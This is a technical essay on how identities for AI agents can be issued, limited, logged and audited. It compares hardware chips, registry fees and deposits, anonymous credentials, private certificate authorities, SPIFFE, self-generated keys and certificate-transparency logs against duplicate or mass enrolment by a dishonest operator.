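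**Virtual chips.** A program can imitate a TPM completely. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes running an attestation protocol on a workstation with a software TPM, and says the experiment shows only that the protocol works. A software TPM lacks a chip manufacturer's certificate, so a registrar can tell it from a real chip only by properly checking for that certificate. Every revision of Drake's draft puts virtual chips in a lower tier, because whoever runs the host machine can create as many as they like.

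A dishonest registrar can avoid the check by inventing fingerprints. The central index catches only duplicates, and the draft states that it cannot detect made-up evidence. Outsiders cannot check either, because the draft keeps fingerprints out of public records. Publishing them would let anyone look for duplicates but would reduce privacy. A USB token's fingerprint is a hash of the manufacturer's name and the serial number, which has eight digits in the draft's example. A laptop could hash all hundred million possible serial numbers in about a minute and match tokens to agents.

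**Bulk purchase.** A supplier who wants three hundred top-tier identities needs three hundred devices, but they don't have to be new. The index never releases a device once it has supported an identity, but a second-hand laptop that nobody has enrolled works as well as a new one.

**Rented machines.** An ordinary cloud server has a virtual TPM, so it qualifies only for the virtual tier. Some companies rent out whole physical servers by the hour. If customers can access the TPM chip, the supplier could rent these servers, enrol each one, use the identities for an hour and leave. Moving an identity to another machine would use up another device, so this method suits short attacks.

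Anyone who controls the device can use its signing key, and the chip can re-create that key on demand. If the device passes to another customer before the first has retired the identity, the new customer could sign as the first customer's agent. The new customer also couldn't enrol the same chip under a new identity.

**Software that uses a genuine chip.** According to the draft, malware on the agent's own machine can get signatures from the chip. The May revision put this outside its scope. A thief who uses such malware has no copy of the key and loses access once the owner removes the malware. But the methods that detect copied keys won't detect this, because every request comes from the same chip and the count rises normally. The supermarket would have to find the thief's orders by comparing suppliers' receipts with its own records.

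Malware could also enrol new identities. An attacker with enough access to use the chips in three hundred infected computers would not need to buy any devices. The computers' owners would later find that the index had already assigned their chips to someone else.

The limit also applies to identities rather than agents, so one chip can sign for a thousand copies of an agent if they all use the same identity.

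### What three hundred identities cost

A fee deters mass enrolment if the total an attacker must pay exceeds the expected gain. If the dishonest supplier expects $20,000 in extra profit from using three hundred fake buyers in one auction, the attack becomes unprofitable when each identity costs more than $20,000 / 300, or about $67.

The prices in this comparison are round assumptions, not quotations.

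| How the supplier gets 300 identities | Assumed cost each | Total | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software keys, no fee | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Smart-contract accounts on Ethereum | $1.14 | $343 | $19,657 |
| Physical servers, rented for an hour | $3 | $900 | $19,100 |
| USB security tokens | $50 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Registry fee | $70 | $21,000 | a loss of $1,000 |

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found that creating a simple smart-contract account on Ethereum takes 381,489 units of gas, which Ethereum uses to measure and charge for computing work. This is about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer. At an assumed price of one billionth of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether, creating the account costs $1.14. The supplier could avoid even this cost by using ordinary wallets, which are free to create.

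Only the registry fee makes this attack unprofitable, and only if the supplier uses the identities once. The tokens and identities still work after the auction, so if the supplier can use them in four auctions before anyone objects, the total gain is $80,000 and the fee would have to exceed $267. Under Drake's draft, nobody can revoke an identity as a punishment, so each service has to decide for itself whether to stop accepting one.

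Honest operators pay the same fee. At $70 per agent, the supermarket would pay $3,500 for its fifty purchasing agents, and a company with 5,000 agents would pay $350,000. The company could reduce the bill by sharing one identity among many agents, but then it would lose the benefits of separate keys.

A refundable deposit is easier on honest operators. If the registry keeps the deposit only when it catches an abuser, the attack stops paying once

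*D* > *G* / (*k* × *p*)

where *D* is the deposit per identity, *G* the attacker's gain, *k* the number of identities and *p* the chance of being caught. With *p* = 40%, the deposit has to exceed $167. If it is $200, the supplier can expect to lose 300 × 0.4 × $200 = $24,000, which is more than the auction would bring in. The supermarket would have $10,000 tied up. At 5% interest, that would cost it $500 a year.

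Deposits work well only when *p*, the chance of being caught, is already fairly high. If it is 5%, the deposit has to exceed $1,333, and the supermarket has to set aside more than $66,000. Deposits also give somebody the power to confiscate money, and a registry that wrongly flags customers of the same platform as one operator would be fining honest people.

A registry can also limit how fast agents enrol. For software-only identities, Drake's May revision suggested starting with a limit of twenty enrolments per hour from each internet address. At that rate, the supplier could register three hundred agents in fifteen hours from one address, or in one hour from fifteen addresses. The October revision leaves such limits to the registrars and the registry operator.

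### Quotas for companies

A quota has to be tied to something harder to multiply than keys. For companies, the obvious candidate is the Legal Entity Identifier, an optional field in the ANS log. It is a 20-character code, and each legal entity is meant to have only one. Accredited issuers check applicants against official company records.

If a registry required the code in every entry and allowed sixty agents per company, the supermarket's fifty agents would be within the limit, but a supplier who enrolled three hundred under one code would exceed it. Anyone could count the entries in the log and see that the supplier had broken the limit or that the registry had ignored its own rule. With several registries, a monitor would have to add up the entries from all of their logs.

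The supplier could instead set up five companies and stay within the limit at each one. The cost of mass enrolment would then be the cost of forming companies, which varies widely between countries. A single limit can't both stop this supplier and accommodate a legitimate group with 5,000 agents, which would need an exception or have to spread its agents over 84 subsidiaries.

It may be better to leave enrolment open and let each service use the code to decide how much weight to give one company. For example, a supplier that receives bids from fifty agents with the same code can treat them as one buyer. This resembles the cap on each funder's influence that Xiong and colleagues propose for reviews, but it relies on a verified code instead of a guess about who funded a wallet.

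### Quotas for people

An individual who runs agents may not have a company, and a registry that asked for passports would hold a sensitive list of who runs which agent. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who.

An issuer, such as a government office, checks each applicant and gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder uses it to create a different pseudonym for each service. A person always has the same pseudonym at a given service, so the service can enforce a quota. Pseudonyms at different services have no visible connection, and the issuer can't trace them either.

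Suppose an auction site accepts five agents per pseudonym. A dishonest supplier could enter five agents with their own credential, but would need sixty people's credentials to enter three hundred. The site would not learn anyone's name. However, the same supplier could also enter five agents at each of a hundred other sites, and nobody could count the total.

A personhood credential shows that a person is behind an account, but the system still needs a reliable link from that person to the agent. Beyer (2026) argues in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* that existing identity systems authenticate software without providing this link. Ganesan's signed mandates can provide it, but they identify the person by name.

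The guarantee also depends on an honest issuer, the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary. A log of issued credentials could expose only large-scale cheating. If an issuer served a city of 200,000 adults and its log contained 260,000 current credentials, something would be wrong, but fifty credentials for invented people would not stand out.

### Credentials that expose overuse

Unlinkable pseudonyms make it hard to enforce one quota across many services. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that its holder can use anonymously up to *n* times in each period. Those uses cannot be linked to one another, but exceeding the limit reveals who the holder is.

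The issuer signs a credential that contains a secret *s*, without learning *s*. From *s* the holder can compute *n* single-use tokens for each period. Token number *j* in period *T* has two parts:

*S* = *F*ₛ(0, *T*, *j*)

*E* = *K* × *F*ₛ(1, *T*, *j*)ᴿ

*F*ₛ is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know *s*. *S* is the token's serial number. *E* is a tag that hides the holder's public key *K*, and *R* is a number that depends on a fresh challenge from the service. The holder also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the issuer signed the credential, that *j* is within the limit, and that the holder computed *S* and *E* correctly, without revealing anything else.

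If *n* is 5, only five serial numbers exist for that holder in that period, so a sixth use must repeat one. The repeated token has the same *S* but a different *R*, and the two tags together reveal *K*:

*K* = (*E*₂^*R*₁ / *E*₁^*R*₂)^(1 / (*R*₁ − *R*₂))

A simplified version with addition shows how two tags from the same token reveal *K*. Let the tag be *K* + *R* × *f*, where *f* is a secret number that belongs to the token. Suppose *K* is 1042 and *f* is 17. With *R* = 3 the tag is 1093, and with *R* = 5 it is 1127. One tag alone fits many possible values of *K*. With both, the difference of 34 equals 2 × *f*, so *f* is 17 and *K* is 1093 − 3 × 17 = 1042. The real scheme uses exponents that nobody knows how to undo, so a single tag stays safe.

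This scheme works well with a transparency log. Suppose agent registries required one token per enrolment, allowed five a month, and published every serial number and tag in a shared log. Readers of the log would learn nothing about people who stayed within the limit. If the supplier enrolled a sixth agent in the same month, anyone could find the repeated serial number and compute the supplier's key. The supplier would need five years to enrol three hundred agents within the limit. The registries would all have to check the same log, and the log would need protection against split views. Otherwise, a holder could use the same token at two registries.

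Copying the credential doesn't help either. A thousand servers with the same secret still have only five tokens a month between them.

The same property can hurt a victim of theft. If a thief copies the credential and both the thief and the owner use token 1, the log exposes the owner's key. This alerts the owner to the theft but also makes the owner appear to have cheated. An agent restored from an old snapshot could also reuse a token by accident. Camenisch and colleagues therefore include an option that keeps a holder anonymous after a small number of repeats. A fleet can avoid accidental repeats by dividing the tokens in advance, with one agent using numbers 1 to 8 and the next using 9 to 16.

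### Exclusion, privacy and sale

Any requirement that is hard for an attacker to meet will also be hard for some honest people. A personhood credential excludes anyone no issuer will recognise, such as someone without identity documents. Adler and colleagues treat fair access as one of the main problems to solve.

Hardware requirements exclude many ordinary agents. Drake includes software-only identities because agents often run in cloud services without a chip of their own, but suggests that a high-security financial service might accept only the top two tiers. Such a policy would refuse the supermarket's cloud agents, while the dishonest supplier could enroll its agents with a box of USB tokens.

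Drake argued in the May revision that agents should be identifiable wherever they go, because the reasons for protecting human pseudonyms, such as dignity and free expression, do not apply to machines. That is reasonable for a company's purchasing agent but much less convincing for an agent that books one person's medical appointments, because a permanent record of the agent is also a record of the person. The October revision acknowledges that an agent's identifier can indirectly expose its operator or user. Ganesan also notes that services can use hardware attestation to link one agent's activity across sites, and leaves a full remedy to later work.

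Anonymous credentials answer the privacy objection better than hardware does, but they make it harder to deal with people who sell them. If sixty people each sold the use of their five agents for $20, a buyer would pay $1,200 for three hundred valid identities, with no repeated tokens or failed proofs. Designers can discourage sales by tying the credential to something the seller would not want to give away, such as access to a bank account. But a seller could keep the credential and approve the buyer's requests, much as malware can use a chip's key without copying it.

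### Whether an agent can be unique

A passport office can limit each person to one passport because people can't be copied. Arbel and colleagues found no obvious way to count AI agents, which can be copied. Chips don't provide a way to do so either, but a registry can enforce one identity per chip without deciding what counts as an agent.

Drake handles this by separating an agent's identity from its hardware and its running copies. The identity belongs to an "independently accountable actor", which may run as many processes and may move to a new device. Services get a lasting name they can attach a history to, but the operator still decides how many accountable actors it has, so the supermarket could reasonably say it has one or fifty.

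The right unit depends on what a service wants to prevent. To detect a stolen key, the supplier needs a separate key for each running copy, whether or not those copies are the same agent. To run a fair auction, it needs to know how many independent owners are bidding. Counting chips is a poor way to estimate the number of owners, because the supermarket might run its fifty agents on one machine while the dishonest supplier buys three hundred tokens.

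If someone can verify who owns the agents, the auction can give each owner one bid, however many agents or keys that owner has. Without that verification, a cost per device at least sets a minimum price for each false identity.

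## Identities that are not publicly issued or logged

A registry's quota or log covers only the agents that enrol with it, and operators do not have to enrol their agents. The supermarket can create credentials for its purchasing agents in an afternoon and tell only the suppliers who will check them. Those credentials may be sound, but an outsider cannot find out how many exist or whether two have the same name.

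### Why public logs leave them out

According to the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the operators of the web's logs refuse certificates from an authority that a company has installed on its own machines. The supermarket therefore couldn't put its private certificates in these logs.

Agents are also losing one way to appear in the public logs. Every web certificate lists its permitted uses, which can include identifying the machine that answers a connection (a server certificate) or the caller (a client certificate). Many public certificates used to allow both, so a purchasing agent could call its suppliers with an ordinary web certificate, which would be publicly logged.

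Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) allows authorities that Chrome trusts to issue new certificates only for servers from 15 March 2027. Some authorities set earlier deadlines. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) set 8 July 2026 as the last day for customers who still needed client certificates, and suggested that many of them would do better with a private authority.

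Chrome's policy will make web certificates easier to supervise, but it does not apply to client certificates or to a company's own certificate authority. Agents that call other services will increasingly identify themselves with certificates that are not in any public log.

### A company's own authority

To run a private certificate authority, the supermarket generates a root key pair, signs its agents' certificates with the private key and sends the root certificate to its suppliers, who install it. A supplier can then check an agent's certificate exactly as it would check a public one, and a valid signature shows that the supermarket vouches for the name in the certificate.

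When certificates are not publicly logged, the only list of them is the issuing authority's own database. An attacker who breaks into the authority can issue a second certificate for purchasing.grocer.example and delete the record of it, and the supermarket's monitor has no independent list to check. A supplier might receive both certificates, but if fifty agents share that name and renew their certificates every day, one more looks normal.

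Suppliers take on a further risk when they install many roots. Suppose a wholesaler has forty customers and trusts all forty roots for any name. An attacker who broke into the smallest customer could then issue a certificate for purchasing.grocer.example, and the wholesaler would accept it. The DigiNotar breach exposed the same weakness on the web, but here no public log would contain the forged certificate. The wholesaler can prevent this by accepting each root only for names under its owner's domain. This takes a little configuration for each customer and limits the damage from a break-in to the attacked customer's agents.

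### SPIFFE

Companies with a lot of software often automate private issuance with SPIFFE, an open standard that gives identities to running programs. An identifier looks like a web address, such as spiffe://grocer.example/purchasing/north. In this example, grocer.example is the trust domain, and SPIFFE's specification requires each trust domain to have an issuing authority.

SPIRE, the software that implements the SPIFFE standard, examines a program and its surroundings when the program starts, such as the machine and cloud account it uses. If these match the company's rules, SPIRE issues a key and a short-lived certificate. CNCF, which hosts the project, presents this in its *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* as a way to give every program new keys as often as every hour.

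A supplier that checks such a certificate learns that the supermarket's own system recently examined the program. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the certificate identifies the container a program runs in but doesn't show what the program will do next. The supplier also can't tell how many other certificates the system has issued, or on what evidence.

Public logging would be awkward even if the log operators allowed it. Fifty agents with hourly certificates need 438,000 certificates a year, about eleven times as many as 5,000 agents with 47-day certificates. Competitors could also see from the entries when each warehouse's agent started and stopped.

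Companies that want to accept each other's SPIFFE identities exchange bundles, which are files containing each trust domain's public keys. A supplier downloads the supermarket's bundle from a web address and checks for updates. SPIFFE allows the operator to add and remove keys, so an attacker who can edit the bundle could add a key, sign identities for any agent in the domain, and remove the key the next day. A supplier that had kept only the latest bundle would have no record of the added key. Keeping a dated copy of every bundle would preserve the evidence, and bundles change far less often than certificates.

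Some SPIFFE credentials are also easy to copy. The standard includes a token format called JWT-SVID, which Kasselman and colleagues describe as a short-lived bearer credential. Anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

### API keys and borrowed logins

An API key has no issuer's signature to check. The service generates a random string, records which account it belongs to, and looks it up whenever somebody presents it. A match proves that the service once gave this string to that account. Because the service issues and checks the keys, it can list every key it has granted and notice an extra one. The customer can do this only for the keys shown on the service's account page, and nobody else can do it.

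Some agents have no key of their own. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, describes people sharing their passwords, tokens and session cookies with agents, and calls this the most pressing security threat to agent systems. The foundation's members reported private equity firms whose AI assistants read email and documents under a partner's login while assessing mergers, and insurers whose agents decided claims under a human adjuster's login. In both cases the records show the person as the one who acted.

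Methods that detect copied keys also fail when an agent borrows a person's login, because the person and the agent already share one credential, as the agents in a fleet with a single key do. The service could flag unusual hours or an unusual pace, but it would also flag an agent that works through the night on a borrowed login.

Practice lags behind the advice to use short-lived credentials. Members of the OpenID Foundation had seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents to use. In March 2026, most language models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required an API key for direct access.

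### Self-generated keys

An agent can also have an identity without an issuer. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are a W3C standard for names that their owners create themselves. In the simplest kind, did:key, the name is an encoded copy of the public key, so anyone who receives the name can extract the key and check the agent's signature without contacting anyone.

If an agent's name is derived from its public key, no issuer can certify a second key under that name, because a different key would produce a different name. The agent's signature also proves that today's caller has the same key as last month's caller. This is enough for a service that only wants to recognise a returning customer, but it doesn't establish who that customer is.

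There is also no limit on the number of names, so the dishonest supplier could have three hundred buying agents almost immediately. Each service would see only the ones that contacted it. If a thief copies a did:key agent's private key, the owner cannot replace the key under the same name, and no issuer can revoke it. The owner has to abandon the name and persuade every service to accept a new one.

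In some designs, issuers certify an agent's attributes but don't issue its identifier. In *AgentDID* (2026), the person or company behind an agent registers a DID for it, and the agent then asks issuers for signed statements about its attributes. To check which language model an agent uses, the issuer sends it a new prompt and tests the reply with a public detection parameter for that model. It also tests whether the agent can use the tools it claims to have. These tests help customers choose an agent, but three hundred agents built on the same model with the same tools would all pass, so an issuer that wanted to limit enrolment would still need to check who owned them.

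### Registries inside one company or among partners

Courtney and colleagues allow for closed versions of the Agent Name Service. A company can run its own registry and log on its internal network, or pay somebody to run them in its cloud account. A group of partners can share what the draft calls an extranet. All use the same protocol as the public service, but they differ in who can read the log and who controls the private authority.

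The inclusion and consistency proofs still work, but a consistency proof helps only someone who has an earlier checkpoint. If every saved checkpoint is on the supermarket's own systems, an administrator could delete an entry, rebuild the tree, sign a new root and replace the old checkpoints. A supplier who later asked to see the log would find nothing wrong with it.

Partners can protect one another from this by sharing a registry. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs from agents that several organisations govern under agreed rules, with no member controlling the whole system. If six wholesalers and the supermarket share a registry and each saves the log's checkpoints, the registry's operator cannot rewrite the log without being noticed. Each member can search for its own names, and the membership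 agreement can limit the number of agents per member. If three hundred unexplained agents appeared, they would have to belong to one of the seven member companies.

In return, the members have to show their entries to one another. A wholesaler or a competitor could learn that the supermarket had started a new purchasing agent for wine. A bank outside the group could not see the log and would have to take a member's word for what it contained.

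### Who refuses unlogged credentials

A log exposes an unauthorised credential only if someone recorded it there. An attacker working with a dishonest issuer will leave the credential out unless the services they want to deceive require proof of logging.

Browsers require certificates to be publicly logged, and Google now requires issuers to log them. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* does not treat issuing an unlogged certificate as misconduct, but Chrome's root program now does so in effect. Since 15 June 2026, certificate authorities in the program have had to log every pre-certificate for a web server before issuing the certificate itself. As a result, DigiCert's customers lost the option to opt out of logging on 1 June, according to its *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*.

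Firefox began requiring certificates to be publicly logged on desktop with version 135 in February 2025, about seven years after Chrome did (Keeler, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, 2025). Until then, an unlogged certificate that failed in Chrome could still deceive a Firefox user. Firefox for Android began enforcing the rule with version 145 (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*, 2026).

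DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, notes that Chrome applies the rule only to certificates that lead back to the roots it includes by default. Firefox has an equivalent restriction. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule after 70 days without a fresh list of logs, so that outdated copies of the browser do not reject valid certificates recorded in new logs. Companies can turn the rule off for chosen domains. Programs that embed Chromium do not enforce it by default, so an agent that browses the web through such a program may accept a certificate that Chrome would reject.

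Most DNS clients don't require certificates to be publicly logged, so the discovery of Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 depended on luck. About 60% of the queries Cloudflare receives at that address use the older, unencrypted form of DNS, which doesn't involve certificates.

Other applications have had trouble enforcing the rule safely. Some used third-party software libraries that relied on Chrome's list of logs, and broke when Google changed the list. Google Chrome's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* explains that, in response, Google froze the lists those libraries download and planned to add two imitation logs, whose private keys it published. Developers can use those keys to make timestamps the libraries will accept, but attackers can too, and Google warns that any certificate can pass the libraries' checks this way without being logged.

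Google recommends that developers rely on the operating system instead, and names Android 16 or later and Apple's platforms. An agent on a Linux server runs on neither. If an attacker obtains an unlogged certificate for a wholesaler's website, a person using Chrome would see a warning, but the supermarket's purchasing agent may well send its orders to the attacker.

Nobody can make the issuers of agent credentials log them, as Chrome can with the issuers of website certificates. Each supplier has to make its own rule, such as refusing orders from any agent that can't show a receipt from an approved log. Such a rule protects only the suppliers that adopt it, because an attacker with an unlogged credential can go to one that hasn't.

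A supplier also has to decide what to do when a check fails because something is broken. The OpenID Foundation wants systems to refuse the connection rather than fall back silently on manual settings or old keys. Suppose the log is down for an hour and the supermarket's fifty agents use hourly certificates. Nearly all of them will need a new receipt during that hour, so up to 400 orders could be delayed. With one-day certificates, most agents would still have a valid receipt. Longer lifetimes make strict enforcement less disruptive, but they also give a thief more time to use a stolen credential.

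### Letting outsiders check a private log

The supermarket can keep its entries private and still prove that it hasn't rewritten them. It logs every certificate its authority issues and asks three outsiders, perhaps its bank, its auditor and a large supplier, to act as witnesses. Every five minutes it sends them the new checkpoint and a consistency proof, which contain hashes and the size of the log but no names.

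Checking the log takes witnesses very little computing. For a log with a million entries, a consistency proof is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, and each witness would receive less than 200 kilobytes of proofs a day. It is harder to find three organisations willing to run a reliable service for somebody else's benefit. If suppliers insist on all three countersignatures, one witness's outage will hold up new certificates. If they accept two, the log keeps running during an outage, but one dishonest witness is enough for the supermarket to show different versions of the log.

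In a dispute, the supermarket can disclose one entry and keep the others private. Suppose a supplier wants payment for an order that arrived at 3:40 p.m., but the supermarket says it revoked North's key at 3 p.m. The supermarket can show the revocation entry, an inclusion proof and the countersigned checkpoint from 3:05. The supplier can then be confident that the supermarket did not invent the revocation after seeing the bill.

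Witnesses do not read the entries, so someone else has to look for duplicate names. The witnesses' checks still help the supermarket against an intruder in its certificate authority, because the intruder can't remove an entry after the next checkpoint. This assumes that the intruder had to log the certificate.

Instead of recruiting witnesses, the supermarket could publish its checkpoints for anyone to save, as the Agent Name Service can do on a public ledger. Nobody would have a duty to check that the checkpoints were consistent, and everyone could see how fast the log was growing. Fifty agents with hourly certificates add 1,200 entries a day, so a competitor who saw the daily count rise to 2,400 could guess that the fleet had doubled. Dummy entries would hide the change but make the log bigger.

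Proofs can leak information too. In the eight-entry log, the inclusion proof for the purchasing agent contained h5, the hash of the neighboring entry. If that entry contained only a name and a date, the supplier could hash likely combinations until one matched h5. To prevent this, the operator can add a long random value to each entry before hashing it and reveal that value only to people allowed to read the entry.

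### Hashed names

If a registry wants name owners to be able to search its log without letting everyone read it, it could publish a hash of each name instead of the name. The supermarket would hash purchasing.grocer.example, search the log for the result and find any entry that it didn't request.

Competitors could do the same by guessing, combining the domains of 1,000 retailers with 100,000 likely agent names, such as "purchasing" or "payroll". As with the serial numbers of USB tokens, a laptop could try all hundred million combinations in about a minute. Random names would resist guessing, but people choose agent names that other people can understand.

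Adding a different random value to each hash does not solve the problem. If the log publishes the value, an attacker has to repeat the guesses for every entry. For a log of 100,000 entries, a laptop would need about 69 days to test all 1,000 retailers, but under two hours to test one. If the value stays secret, the supermarket can't search for an entry an attacker made under its name, because only the registry and the attacker know the value used.

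CONIKS, a key directory for messaging, computes each name's position in the directory from the name and a secret key held by the operator. The operator can prove that a position is correct without revealing the key. Outsiders can't test guesses at names on their own computers and have to ask the operator, which can limit how many lookups each person makes. However, the operator learns which names people look up.

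The web's designers considered and rejected ways to hide names in public certificate logs. Chromium's documentation says that none of the proposals balanced sites' needs against the risk to users, since attackers and untrustworthy authorities could hide certificates in the same way. It suggests that site owners use either a wildcard certificate or a private authority. A wildcard certificate for *.grocer.example keeps "purchasing" out of the log, but a thief who copies its key can pose as every agent the certificate covers. A private authority keeps the names out of the public logs, but those logs then contain no evidence about its certificates.

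### An agreed auditor

The supermarket and its suppliers could choose an auditor who reads the private log under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can look for duplicate names and compare the entries with the supermarket's orders. It can also ask suppliers for some of the certificates that agents presented to them and check that each one is in the log. Without this last step, the auditor would see only what the issuer chose to record.

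An auditor can be better at finding mass enrolment than readers of a public log, because the registry can show the auditor its payment records. If the registry pays for the audit, though, the auditor has a reason not to upset it. The auditor's copy of the records is also a new target for thieves.

Certificate authorities in Chrome's program must have a full audit at least once a year. On that schedule, an attacker could use a one-day certificate hundreds of days before the auditor saw its entry. The auditor would need continuous access to the log to be of much use for short-lived credentials.

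### Looking up an entry privately

A supplier that asks a registry whether purchasing.grocer.example is in its log reveals that it is probably about to do business with the supermarket. That information could be valuable to a registry operator that also sells advertising or competes with the supplier. Courtney and colleagues do not make the registry responsible for the privacy of queries, and recommend that search services protect it.

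The simplest protection is for the agent to carry its receipt, so the supplier doesn't need to query the log. However, the receipt may be out of date or come from one of several versions of the log.

Private information retrieval allows a client to fetch an entry without telling the server which one. An early version stores copies of the database on two servers that do not cooperate. Suppose a supplier wants entry 6 out of eight. It picks a random set of entries, say 2, 3, 6 and 7, and asks the first server to combine them with XOR, which cancels anything combined twice. It asks the second server for the combination of 2, 3 and 7. When the supplier combines the two answers, entries 2, 3 and 7 cancel and entry 6 remains. Each server receives only a random-looking set, so neither can tell which entry the supplier wanted.

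The servers must process about half the database for every query, which is impractical for a log with billions of entries. Newer methods can use one server or do less work per query, but they generally require heavy preparation, more communication or storage on the client's machine, according to *Gyokuro* (Nakatsuka, Dutly and colleagues, 2026). *Gyokuro* also reports that browsers that do audit logs hide each query only within a group of possible certificates.

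Gyokuro lets a client check whether a certificate was logged without asking the log about that certificate. The log's software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that lets outsiders verify which program it is running. When a certificate arrives, the software signs a receipt that includes its current counter, say 41. After it has received a fixed number of certificates, it writes them to the database and raises the counter to 42. Later, the client asks only for the current counter. If the value is above 41, the software has sent the certificate's batch to the database.

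The client must also check that nobody removed the batch afterwards. The software keeps a running hash of everything it has received, and an independent monitor computes the same hash from its own copy of the database. If the hashes match, the certificate is in the monitor's copy. In tests a lookup took about 7 milliseconds, and one processor core could answer around 1,400 a second, regardless of the log's size.

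Nakatsuka and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack on the hardware could break this guarantee. The client also needs an honest monitor, because a private lookup alone does not protect against split views. For a small registry with a few thousand agents, it may be easier to let suppliers download the entire log each day and search it locally.

### Who could notice

The top two rows of this table assume that relying parties refuse credentials without proof of logging. If they don't, an attacker can issue a credential without logging it, and the third row applies. API keys also belong in the third row, but a service usually has no call count to compare for them, so a copied key may be discovered only through odd behaviour or an unexpected bill.

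| Identity | Duplicate issuance | Mass enrolment | Copied key | Rewritten history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly logged | The name's owner, by comparing the log with its own records | Anyone can look for patterns; only someone who verifies the owners can confirm it | A service that finds a repeated call number, or the owner from services' receipts | Anyone with an earlier checkpoint, including witnesses |
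| Privately logged with outside checkpoints | The issuer, and any owner or auditor allowed to read the entries | The issuer, and an auditor who can read the entries and payment records; others see at most the log's growth | The same service or owner; the log does not help | Witnesses and anyone else with an earlier checkpoint |
| Privately issued without a log | The issuer, if its own records are intact; a service that receives both credentials may suspect it | The issuer; each service sees only the agents that contact it | The same service or owner | Nobody outside the issuer |
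| Self-issued | Cannot occur when the name is the key | Nobody reliably; each service sees only the keys that contact it | The same service or owner, but no issuer can revoke the key | No record of issuance exists |
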